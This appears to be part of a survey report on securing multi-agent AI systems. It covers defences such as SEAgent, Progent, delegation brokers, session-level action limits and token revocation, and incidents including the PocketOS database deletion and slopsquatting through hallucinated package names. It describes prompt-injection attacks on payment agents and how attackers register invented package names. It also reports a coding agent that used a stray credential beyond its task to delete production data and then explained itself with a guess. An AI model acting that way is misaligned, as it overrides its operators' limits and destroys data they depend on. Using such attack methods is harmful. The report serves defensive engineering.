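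SEAgent may also miss attacks that pass through more than one agent. The published algorithm compares a rule only with paths that have the same number of nodes. Read literally, the first rule covers a path from a tool through one agent to a second tool, but not a path through two agents. It would therefore miss the version of the front-door attack in which a search result misleads an honest search agent. According to the paper, the asterisk in a rule covers indirect routes, so the software may catch longer paths that the printed algorithm would miss. The single-agent tests wouldn't have revealed this difference, so a company should test paths through several agents before relying on SEAgent for a team of agents.

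The first rule in the paper refers to an "integrality" label, but the paper's grammar for rules accepts only "integrity". This slip is probably harmless in the paper, but spelling mistakes matter more in a system that allows actions by default. A misspelled prohibition can go unnoticed there until an attack succeeds, whereas a misspelled permission in a default-deny system stops someone's work and prompts a complaint.

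A company could reverse the default with a general rule that denies every call above low sensitivity. The engine checks specific rules first, so it should reach this one last. The company would then have to write a rule for every legitimate flow, which brings back the difficulty of knowing in advance what each task needs. That effort is clearly worthwhile for the payment tool, but probably not for a tool that looks up exchange rates.

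Wrong labels can also prevent a correct rule from applying. In a test on 80 tools, a language model's labels agreed with those of human reviewers with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the score for sensitivity was only 0.77. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while the reviewers rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. With the lower rating, the first rule would not cover the tool. The InjecAgent results are based on the reviewers' labels wherever the two disagreed, so they show how SEAgent performs after careful human checking.

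Pressure to reduce false alarms can make labels worse. Both false alarms on API-Bank came from agents that had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted in real use, even though anyone can edit Wikipedia and they instruct the labelling model to treat text from public channels as unfiltered. Making an exception for those two harmless combinations would be safer.

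### Progent and limits on individual tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any tool call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task, covering both the tools and the details of the calls, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then logically compares the proposed rules with the current ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once. A person must approve any change that adds permissions, unless the company has set the system to refuse all additions. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

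On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues report, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The approval step is a good safeguard against this unless the company has set the system to approve everything automatically.

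It protects less well against misuse of permissions that are already too broad. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the rules first allow Slack messages to anyone, then narrow to one recipient after the agent looks up the user's Slack name. If the purchasing rules initially allowed payments to any account, a fraudulent email could persuade the model to narrow them to the thief's account. That change removes permissions, so it would take effect without approval. The payment agent's rules should initially allow only the accounts on file. A new account would then count as an added permission, and the finance manager would see the request.

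Limits on single calls also fail when several agents share one allowance. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants one item, and an orchestrating agent delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. SEAgent's rules can't count purchases or add up sums, so its graph wouldn't prevent this. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before it buys. The balance check and the reservation must happen in a single step, or two agents could both claim the last item.

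These controls all act on tool calls, so they do little to prevent false statements to people. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* makes this criticism of Progent, and it also applies to SEAgent. If the analyst repeats a fraudster's claim that a new bank account is confirmed, and the finance manager enters the payment herself, the payment involves no agent tool call that SEAgent could block.

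## A delegation broker: authority that narrows at every step

Progent and SEAgent decide whether an agent may make a particular tool call, but neither checks the credential behind the call. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, point out that a policy engine can apply its rules correctly to a stolen or over-broad credential and still let the wrong program act. They propose a broker, software that sits between agents and tools and issues a new, narrower credential whenever one agent hands work to another.

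### Assuming that the agent is already hijacked

Dantuluri and Sundi judge a multi-agent system by what happens when an attacker completely controls a model's output. Even then, the hijacked agent must not be able to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it or use a credential stolen from another program, and its actions must leave a record that investigators can trace. This standard doesn't depend on how often prompt injection succeeds, which seems right if David C is correct that there may never be a complete fix.

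The paper considers four threats, all of which could arise in the purchasing system:

- **Confused deputy.** A supplier's email persuades the payment agent to use its genuine access for a thief.
- **Token theft.** Someone copies the payment agent's token and uses it from another machine.
- **Privilege escalation.** Planted text leads the analyst to ask for payment rights that its task doesn't need.
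- **Compromised sub-agent.** An attacker controls the installed currency agent, which holds far more authority than it takes to convert dollars into euros.

From these threats, Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements:

1. A cryptographic record connects every agent's authority to a person who granted it.
2. Each delegation can narrow authority but never widen it.
3. A credential works only for the program that received it.
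4. Credentials expire quickly.
5. The system replaces keys and secrets automatically.
6. When someone withdraws authority, the enforcement points find out promptly.
7. A log that reveals any tampering ties each privileged action to its delegation chain.
8. Software outside the model makes every access decision.

The other requirements depend on the last one. If the model decides what an agent may do, anyone who hijacks the model controls the agent's permissions. An instruction in the payment agent's prompt to "always ask before paying more than €10,000" fails this requirement because planted text can override it.

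### Findings on LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP

Dantuluri and Sundi first built a system with none of these protections, in which all the agents shared one broad bearer token and the model decided what was allowed. All four attacks succeeded, as one would expect. They then assessed three frameworks for building agents, along with MCP's authorisation rules, but ran only one of these.

| Product | How they assessed it | Finding, with default settings |
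| --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it, with a scripted agent in place of a model | Meets none of the eight requirements and stops none of the four threats |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that executes tools | Meets none and stops none |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that executes tools | Meets none and stops none |
| MCP authorisation, 28 July 2026 version | Read the specification | Provides short-lived tokens, meets several other requirements in part, and partly protects against token theft |

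The scripted agent is a fair substitute because the test concerns what an agent can do after it is hijacked, not how easily a model can be hijacked. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the test shows that developers have to add one themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which reached the same conclusion about LangGraph and found a similar gap in LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit.

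MCP does better because it builds on OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to a service on a user's behalf. Under MCP's July 2026 revision, when an authorisation response names the server that issued it, the client must now check that name before going further, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The client must also never reuse its credentials with a different authorisation server. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, says such changes reduce the chance that one system will wrongly accept an authorisation meant for another.

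These rules protect the connection between a client and a server. They don't narrow the orchestrator's authority when it passes a task to the payment agent, and Dantuluri and Sundi identify this as MCP's main gap. (Their two assessments of MCP disagree about key replacement, revocation and logging, so the finer gradings are unreliable.)

Many companies don't even follow the existing rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered their tools without authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

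### What the existing standards supply

Most of the parts for a better system already exist. The table follows Dantuluri and Sundi's reading of the standards.

| Standard | What it supplies | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Swaps one token for another that records who is acting for whom | Ties the new token to no particular program, and only partly ensures that it is narrower |
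| SPIFFE | Gives each running program a cryptographic identity and renews its keys | Doesn't settle what the program may do |
| Mutual TLS | Ties a token to the certificate that a program presents when it connects | Doesn't cover permissions or delegation |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a private key, which the program uses to sign a proof with each request | Doesn't cover permissions or delegation |
| Macaroons | Let any holder add restrictions that later holders cannot remove | Tie a token to its holder only in part, and don't renew keys |
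| Biscuit | Offers removal-proof restrictions like those of macaroons, in a format based on public-key signatures | Ties a token to its holder only in part, and doesn't renew keys |

A macaroon relies on a function called HMAC, which turns a message and a key into a short fingerprint. The issuer keeps a secret key k and computes

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

To add a restriction c₁, such as "only invoice 4471", the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes on s₁ in place of s₀. The next holder can add another restriction the same way, but it cannot remove the first because it cannot recover s₀ from s₁. The issuer knows k, so it can recompute the whole chain and check whether the final fingerprint matches. With Biscuit, a tool can check a token without holding a secret that would also let it forge one.

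With macaroons and Biscuit, an agent can narrow a token without contacting anyone. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for delegation between agents, uses macaroons because token exchange needs another call to the identity server at every handover. But a token that a tool can check entirely offline is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), so the extra call is probably worth making for a payment agent.

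Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that meets all eight requirements, and no agreed way to combine several standards so that each handover produces a narrow, short-lived token tied to one agent and checked outside the model. One proposal is AIP, which *InterSAGE* (2026) describes as a chain of tokens that combines identity, narrowed authority and provenance, and works with both MCP and A2A.

### One payment and two delegations

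Suppose the finance manager logs in at 9:30 and tells the orchestrator to settle the week's invoices. Invoice 4471 is in dollars, so the payment agent needs help from the currency agent. The broker might issue these three tokens:

| Step | Holder | Permissions | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The manager's grant, 9:30 | Orchestrator | Read invoices and contracts; look up exchange rates; pay suppliers on file, up to €40,000 in total | 10:30 |
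| First delegation, 9:40 | Payment agent | Look up exchange rates; pay invoice 4471 once, up to €8,200, to the account on file | 9:45 |
| Second delegation, 9:41 | Currency agent | Look up exchange rates | 9:42 |

1. The manager's login provides the starting point of the chain. The broker creates a token from her grant and ties it to the orchestrator's workload identity.
2. The orchestrator asks for a token for the payment agent. The broker confirms that the orchestrator is the rightful holder of the first token and that the request stays within its permissions and expiry time. It then signs a new token that only the payment agent can use.
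3. The payment agent asks for a token for the currency agent, and the broker repeats these checks.
4. The currency agent requests an exchange rate. The request goes through the broker, which checks the signature, the holder, the restrictions and whether anyone has revoked the token or one of its parents. It also records the chain from the manager to the currency agent.

An attacker who controls the currency agent can now look up exchange rates for one minute but can't make a payment. An outside program that copies the token can't use it. An attacker who controls the payment agent can pay one genuine invoice to the account on file, and so gains little.

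Signatures alone cannot limit a token to one use, because a copy carries the same valid signature, so some component has to count uses. In *AgentCap* (2026), a similar design, each token covers a single action on a single resource and has a budget of calls, and a gateway tracks how many remain. A delegated token cannot have a larger budget or later expiry than its parent, and it must allow strictly fewer further delegations, which limits the length of the chain.

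The broker prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it has, but the agent can still pass on all of it. An orchestrator that is hijacked or makes a mistake could request a payment token with its own full €40,000 limit, and the broker would approve the request. The company therefore needs a fixed limit for each role, so that the payment agent can never receive authority to pay more than one invoice, whatever the orchestrator requests.

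### How far the broker's results go

Dantuluri and Sundi wrote the broker in about 160 lines of Python. It blocked all four attacks that had succeeded against the unprotected system. They also attacked its design directly in 11 ways, such as removing a restriction, using an expired token, and delegating a token the agent didn't hold. All 11 failed, and so did 200,000 random or altered tokens. With a sound signature scheme, random forgeries should almost never succeed, so the 200,000 attempts mostly test for programming errors.

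One further attack worked, as expected from the design. An attacker who could present the victim's workload identity could also use the victim's stolen token. The protection against token theft is therefore only as strong as the system that issues those identities.

The broker greatly reduced the blast radius. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with an ordinary bearer token could reach all 8,100 actions in the test environment, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The size of the gap depends on the number of actions and the size of the tasks, both of which Dantuluri and Sundi chose. They consider it more important that a protected agent's reach depends on its task and doesn't grow with the company's systems.

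On a laptop, each decision took about 2.6 microseconds and each token exchange about 5.4, excluding network time. A broker on a separate server would add a network round trip to every tool call, but this would usually be much shorter than a language model's response time.

These results are better treated as a demonstration of the design than as evidence about a working product. The environment was synthetic, no live model took part, and nobody has connected the broker to the frameworks in the study. Dantuluri and Sundi have not released the code, so others can't repeat the tests. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, but the measurements come from the small demonstrator. A company that adopted such a broker would depend on it heavily. Anyone who stole the broker's signing secret could create tokens for every agent, much as a compromised Provider could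 undermine SAGA's control over contact between agents.

The broker also can't block every confused deputy. It stops a manipulated agent from acting outside its grant, but like Hardy's capabilities, it can't help if the grant itself allows payment to a thief's account, for instance because someone has already changed the account on file.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

Narrow tokens also do not prevent the danger that Chris Webber of Teleport described, in which each agent stays within its permissions but the agents together do harm. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses this with a record of what all the agents in a session have done. A gateway outside the model checks this record before allowing the next action.

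Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions that are forbidden (X). When an agent with scope 1 delegates to an agent whose role has scope 2, the new scope is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but it inherits every prohibition from either. Whatever its predecessors have already spent counts against its budget, so delegation can't reset a spending limit.

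The purchasing company could forbid the pair "read bank details" and "send external email". Once the analyst had read the details, the gateway would refuse the intake agent's email. An attacker might evade this rule by copying the details into a file and sending it through an internal channel, so Muruaga also allows rules about longer sequences, such as read, then write, then send.

The pair is forbidden in either order, which could be inconvenient. If the intake agent had emailed a supplier a harmless question, the analyst could no longer look up bank details in that session. The person who starts the session can declare an exception in advance, but that would also permit the leak.

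Muruaga tested the method by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the model had already given in.

| Attack | Succeeded without the method | Succeeded with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out, AgentDojo | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| Destruction, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

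The 0% results depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee also requires the gateway to decide on actions one at a time, so that two agents can't pass the check together. Because Muruaga wrote separate rules for each benchmark, a company with less well-defined tools should expect more gaps.

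The 60.4% figure is the most relevant to payment fraud. These attacks needed only one action, which was within the agent's scope, so there was no combination of actions to forbid. A payment to the wrong account is often an attack of this kind.

The method also stopped some legitimate work. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are the closest to purchasing, the agent completed 69% without the method, 50% under its strict setting, and 59% when a simulated person approved sensitive actions. Across all the tasks, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strict setting and 8.6 with simulated approval.

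Another gap is that the record covers only one session. In Muruaga's own tests, an attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it out in another. An agent that keeps notes could do the same without any special trick, by reading the bank details on Monday and emailing them on Tuesday.

### Cutting authority after an alarm

The token and the list of forbidden combinations normally stay the same while a task runs, even if the company learns halfway through that something has gone wrong. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, distinguish between the authority an agent received, D, and the authority it can use at the moment, E. Their basic rule is

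E ⊆ D

so E can shrink after an alarm and recover later, but can never exceed D. More fully,

E = D ∩ C ∩ K

where C is what the agent's branch of the workflow may do in its current mode, and K is what policy permits given the reported condition of the agent and of those above it in the chain. The mode can be normal, restricted or "jail", which permits only a short list of safe operations.

Suppose the payment agent's D is {read invoice, pay}. A monitoring system then reports that the orchestrator may be compromised. Under the policy, permission to pay depends on the orchestrator's status but permission to read does not, so the payment agent's E becomes {read invoice}. The payment agent's token hasn't changed or expired, but its next payment request fails. The request would also fail if the orchestrator's status record were missing or out of date.

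Alarms also travel up the chain. If the payment agent reads something malicious, the policy can put that agent's branch into jail mode and require the orchestrator to recheck any action that depends on it. Khan and Syed limit the effect to the affected branch so that one alarm doesn't stop the whole company.

This limit could cause trouble in purchasing. The fraudulent invoice enters through the intake agent, but the orchestrator delegates to the intake and payment agents on separate branches. An alarm about the intake agent would restrict the payment only if the policy treated the payment as dependent on the intake agent's work. SEAgent's graph would show that connection because it tracks information flow rather than delegation.

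Khan and Syed have not built the system. Their paper gives definitions, a decision procedure and worked examples, but no measurements of how many attacks the method contains, how long its decisions take or how much legitimate work it interrupts. They say a proper test should compare it with ordinary checks on each request, using the same permissions and varying where and when the alarms occur. The test should also include a conventional policy engine that receives the same alarms, because it might do nearly as well.

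The results would depend heavily on the alarms, which Khan and Syed leave to other systems. A missed alarm leaves E equal to D, while a false alarm stops the payments. An attacker who learned how to cause false alarms could therefore stop payments at will.

### The cost of slow revocation

An alarm is useful only if it reaches the enforcement point in time. Suppose a tool accepts any unexpired token without asking whether someone has revoked it. If an agent makes v calls a second and its token has T seconds left, then the number of calls it can make after revocation is

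v × T

With 20 calls a second and a token that lasts 300 seconds, this is

20 × 300 = 6,000 calls

in the worst case, when the company revokes the token just after issuing it. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is 3,000. A person who clicked once every ten seconds would manage at most 30. A five-minute token seems short by the standards of an office login, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests that length. For a hijacked analyst, it could be enough time to copy 6,000 supplier records.

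*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares four ways of limiting this damage. In one simulation, an agent made 100 calls per time step, and the company revoked the agent's credential at the start.

| Method | Calls after revocation |
| --- | --- |
| Wait for the token to expire after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Have the agent check periodically, about every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Send the revocation at once, with a delay of 5 steps | 500 |
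| Limit each token to 50 calls | 50 |

The simulation uses a fixed speed and fixed delays, so it matches Parakhin's formulas exactly but doesn't show how a real network would behave. Parakhin works at Okta, which sells identity software. Still, the main conclusion follows from simple logic: a limit on calls works however fast the agent is, while a limit on time lets a faster agent do more.

Limits on calls slow the work, as they did in SAGA. At 20 calls a second, ten calls take half a second. If each renewal takes 165 milliseconds, a ten-call limit adds a third to that time, while a 100-call limit adds only about 3%. The analyst could reasonably have the larger limit for routine lookups. For payments, *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a better design, in which each token authorises one specific action and works only once. Revoking an agent's token in that design also invalidates every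 token that descends from it.

Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging 50 calls, and that revocation can't make an agent forget what it has already read. Even without an attack, a token can remain valid after its task is complete. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives this as an example of authorisation decay. In purchasing, the broker should cancel the payment token as soon as the bank confirms the payment, even if the token has four minutes left.

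Even immediate revocation may not stop work that another system has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has left a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside service. The company cancels the task and revokes the token, and the agent's process ends. The queued message can still turn the reservation into a real transaction, because nothing checks the token again at that point. Cancelling the task through MCP or A2A may not stop the work either, since both protocols treat cancellation as a request.

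Zhu and Wang propose a barrier at each service that can still complete the work. After the company withdraws its authority, the service must reject anything that depends on that authority and account for anything it accepted earlier. In their small set of tests, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone and after the authority was withdrawn without a barrier. Withdrawing the authority with a barrier in place stopped the action. If a service can't provide the necessary evidence, their system reports the result as indeterminate rather than assuming the work has stopped.

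For example, if the agent schedules a payment on Monday for Friday, revoking its token on Wednesday prevents new payments but doesn't cancel that one, because the bank already has the instruction. The finance manager has to cancel the payment with the bank, and until the bank confirms the cancellation, she should assume that the money will leave on Friday.

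## PocketOS and invented packages: code and commands written by agents

Revoking an agent's token cannot bring back data that the agent has deleted. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car-rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. During a routine task, the agent found and used a credential that the task didn't require. Nobody had attacked PocketOS or planted an instruction for the agent.

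Coding agents can also do harm by naming software packages that don't exist. A criminal can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for an agent to install it. In both cases, the damage comes from a command that runs before anyone has read it.

### The deletion

PocketOS used Cursor, a popular coding assistant, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane describes how the agent deleted the company's production database the day before. The agent was working in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single request containing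 the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. That caution is fair, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for an earlier action even if the explanation is false. Railway has published the same command, which is better evidence of what the agent did.

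### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. It was a bearer token, so it worked for the agent as well as for him. He writes that Railway never warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token in effect had full rights.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. It also had a separate method for outside applications, with permissions that the user grants individually. PocketOS used the broadest type of token, which covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

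The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Abdelwahab describes tokens that are limited in where they work, while Crane also wanted limits on what a token could do there. A token limited to staging would have saved the database. But custom domains usually belong to the production service, so even a carefully chosen token for this job might have covered production, and it could presumably still have deleted the volume. Under least privilege, the token would have been able only to change domains.

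Some people on social media said Crane had given the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The blast radius is the same either way, because an agent can use any credential it can read, whatever the credential's owner intended.

People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately and without confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests. This behavior is reasonable for a script with fixed steps, but much less so for an agent.

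### What Railway recovered

At first the loss looked permanent. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume erased them too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data had been recovered, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all of it back. He explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway has since made API deletions reversible for 48 hours, and it now delays deleting backups as well.

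### Escalation without an attacker

By Ji and colleagues' definition, the agent escalated its privileges, because its task did not require deleting a volume. Their defence, SEAgent, would probably still have allowed the call, because its four test rules check for information from an untrusted source and the agent had apparently read only the company's own files. The PocketOS incident contradicts Ji and colleagues' assumption that only hostile text leads agents to exceed a request.

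Other defences would also have had little to detect. A filter for prompt injection would have found no injected text, and the token passed Railway's check because it was genuine. The agent wasn't a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, since nobody without authority had asked for the deletion. Crane had the right to delete the volume, and the agent used that right when he hadn't asked it to.

Crane says that both Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules restricted destructive commands. He concludes that such instructions are only advice to a model, and that the token system and the API must enforce the restrictions. Dantuluri and Sundi take the same view.

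Cursor has some protections outside the model, but they have gaps. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a thread on the company's forum about another user's loss, Cursor's support staff explain that its file-deletion protection covers the built-in tools but not commands the agent runs in a terminal. The PocketOS agent also used a terminal command, and it deleted data on another company's servers, so this protection probably wouldn't have stopped it.

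The UK government's AI Security Institute also saw agents act outside their assigned scope in tests during 2026. A company therefore has to limit what its agents can do by mistake, as well as keep hostile text away from them.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages that other people wrote. They download these from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that sounds right but doesn't exist. Researchers call this package hallucination.

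Spracklen and colleagues presented the standard measurement of invented package names at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, based on 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that invented names made up an average of 5.2% of package references from the commercial models in that study and 21.7% from the open-source ones. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall share as 19.7%, which suggests that the open-source models supplied most of the references. Spracklen and colleagues found 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were produced by only one model each.

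Attackers can exploit recurring names because anyone with an email address can register an unused name for free, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the package names they invent, and uploads malicious code under those names. Later, another developer asks a similar question and gets the same name. The package manager, the program that downloads packages, installs whatever is registered under it, and the attacker's code can run during the installation. Security specialists call this slopsquatting. Churilov estimates that it would cost an attacker about $1,160 to survey models on the same scale as he did.

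An invented package name does little harm while nobody owns it, because the installation fails. Once an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds, which removes the most obvious sign that the model made a mistake. If an agent installs packages automatically, the attacker's code runs in the agent's environment and can reach the data and network connections there.

### Rates on newer models

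Churilov asked five newer models the same programming questions in April 2026, collected 199,840 answers, and checked the package names in them against the live registries that November.

| Model | Invented share of package references | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented package |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
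| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed for at least one leading open model. The commercial models have improved little: GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study, invented 3.59% of its references, slightly less than the best of these five. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share in the last column partly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

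These are not the strongest models now available, and Churilov tested them without tools to look up packages. The questions have also been public since January 2025. If the newer models were trained on them, their true rates could be higher.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study, but they account for about 42% of the invented references. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of several AI companies at once, although the registries' rules block some of the names.

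Few people seem to have tried this so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one of them with malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that period, and those names were registered no more often than the unpublished ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the main comparison could have detected only a very large effect, roughly a rise from 1% to 10.5%.

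Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a package in 2.75% of answers, and someone later registered about 1.1% of the invented names. Multiplying these rates gives about three answers in 10,000 that include a name someone later registered. This estimate is rough because it assumes all the names are equally common, whereas a sensible attacker would register the ones that models repeat most.

Other tests give much higher rates. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. The figure fell to 19.3% when the models always chose the most likely next token. It would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted the modules that come with Python as inventions. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the models, the questions and the method of counting.

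A model may also accept the name of a package that doesn't exist when someone else supplies it. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request for help with a nonexistent npm package fooled 16 of 17 models. DeepSeek V3.2 responded with an installation command, a usage example and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. These are single examples, so they don't establish a general rate, but they are worrying for multi-agent systems, where one agent can invent a package and ask another to install it.

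### Five controls

The standard controls for agent-written code would have affected the two cases differently.

| Control | PocketOS deletion | Malicious package under an invented name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated execution without standing credentials | Would have prevented it if the token was outside the isolated environment | Lets the package run, but leaves it no lasting credentials to steal |
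| Approved package sources | No effect | Prevents the installation unless someone has approved the package |
| Independent review before a command runs | Could have prevented it if the reviewer knew what the volume held | Could prevent the installation if the reviewer checks who published the package |
| Separate rights to write and to deploy | Would have prevented it if no stray token crossed the boundary | Can keep the package out of production, but not out of the agent's own environment |
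| Backups the agent cannot reach | Would have allowed a quick recovery | Restore destroyed data, but can't undo a theft |

**Isolation.** The agent works in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files for its task. A support reply in another Cursor forum thread, *Your AI assistant completely deleted all my files from my computer*, recommends this along with regular backups. Isolation wouldn't have helped PocketOS if the token was in the project folder and someone had copied the whole folder into the container. A company should first search the files for credentials, then give the agent a short-lived credential for staging, perhaps through a broker like the one Dantuluri and Sundi propose. A sender-constrained token is safer only if the agent can't also read the matching private key.

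Isolation also leaves the contents of the container exposed. A malicious package can read the data there or alter the code the agent is writing, and that code may later go into production. In the purchasing system, the analyst's script for reconciling two ledgers could run on copies of those ledgers, with no database credentials and no internet access. A malicious package could then corrupt the result but would have no direct way to send the ledgers out.

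**Approved sources.** The company runs its own registry of approved packages and blocks the agent's access to public ones. Trying to install an invented package then produces an error, even if an attacker has registered its name publicly. Checking only that a package exists would not stop the attack, because the attacker's package does exist. *PackMonitor* proposes monitoring a model's output as it writes to prevent invented names, but any such defence has the same weakness if it uses the public registry as its list of real packages.

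This control takes time, since someone has to examine each new package before an agent can use it. It also doesn't help when a later update makes an approved package harmful.

**Review before execution.** Code review usually happens before new code goes into production, which would have been too late in both cases. The PocketOS agent ran its command directly, and a malicious package can act as soon as the agent installs it to test a script. The reviewer therefore has to see the command before it runs. Cursor users can arrange this by turning off automatic execution of terminal commands.

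Even then, a person may not have enough information to decide. The PocketOS command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that it held production data. Package names are also easy to misread. Of the 104 invented names that all five models produced, 54 are one character away from a real one.

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. He suggests typing the volume's name, but an agent could look up the name and type it. He also suggests approval by text message, which would be safer, provided the agent can't read the messages and the words "production database" appear clearly in the request.

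An agent that writes code can propose a change, while a different program with its own workload identity applies it to production after approval. The stray token at PocketOS would have let an agent bypass this separation because it worked across the whole account. To enforce the separation, a company has to find every credential that can be used to alter production, including old ones created for small jobs.

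Railway now encourages agents to connect through its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects an agent may reach, and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call. If it finds an old token on the disk, it can also bypass the MCP server and call the API directly, as this one did. Abdelwahab's claim that the MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

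**Backups** are the most dependable of the five against accidental deletion because they work even if nobody foresaw the mistake. They should be in a separate account, under credentials that no agent can read, and the company should practise restoring them. Railway's new 48-hour delay offers some of the same protection, but only if someone notices the deletion within two days. PocketOS noticed immediately because its customers couldn't work, but the loss of old tax records might go unnoticed for months.

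### Review by a second agent

A second agent can check every command without getting tired. With read-only access to Railway, it could have found out which environment the PocketOS volume belonged to. For a package, it could check when the name first appeared in the registry and who published it. The second agent should start from the user's original request, because a reviewer that saw only the first agent's reasoning at PocketOS might well have accepted the guess about staging.

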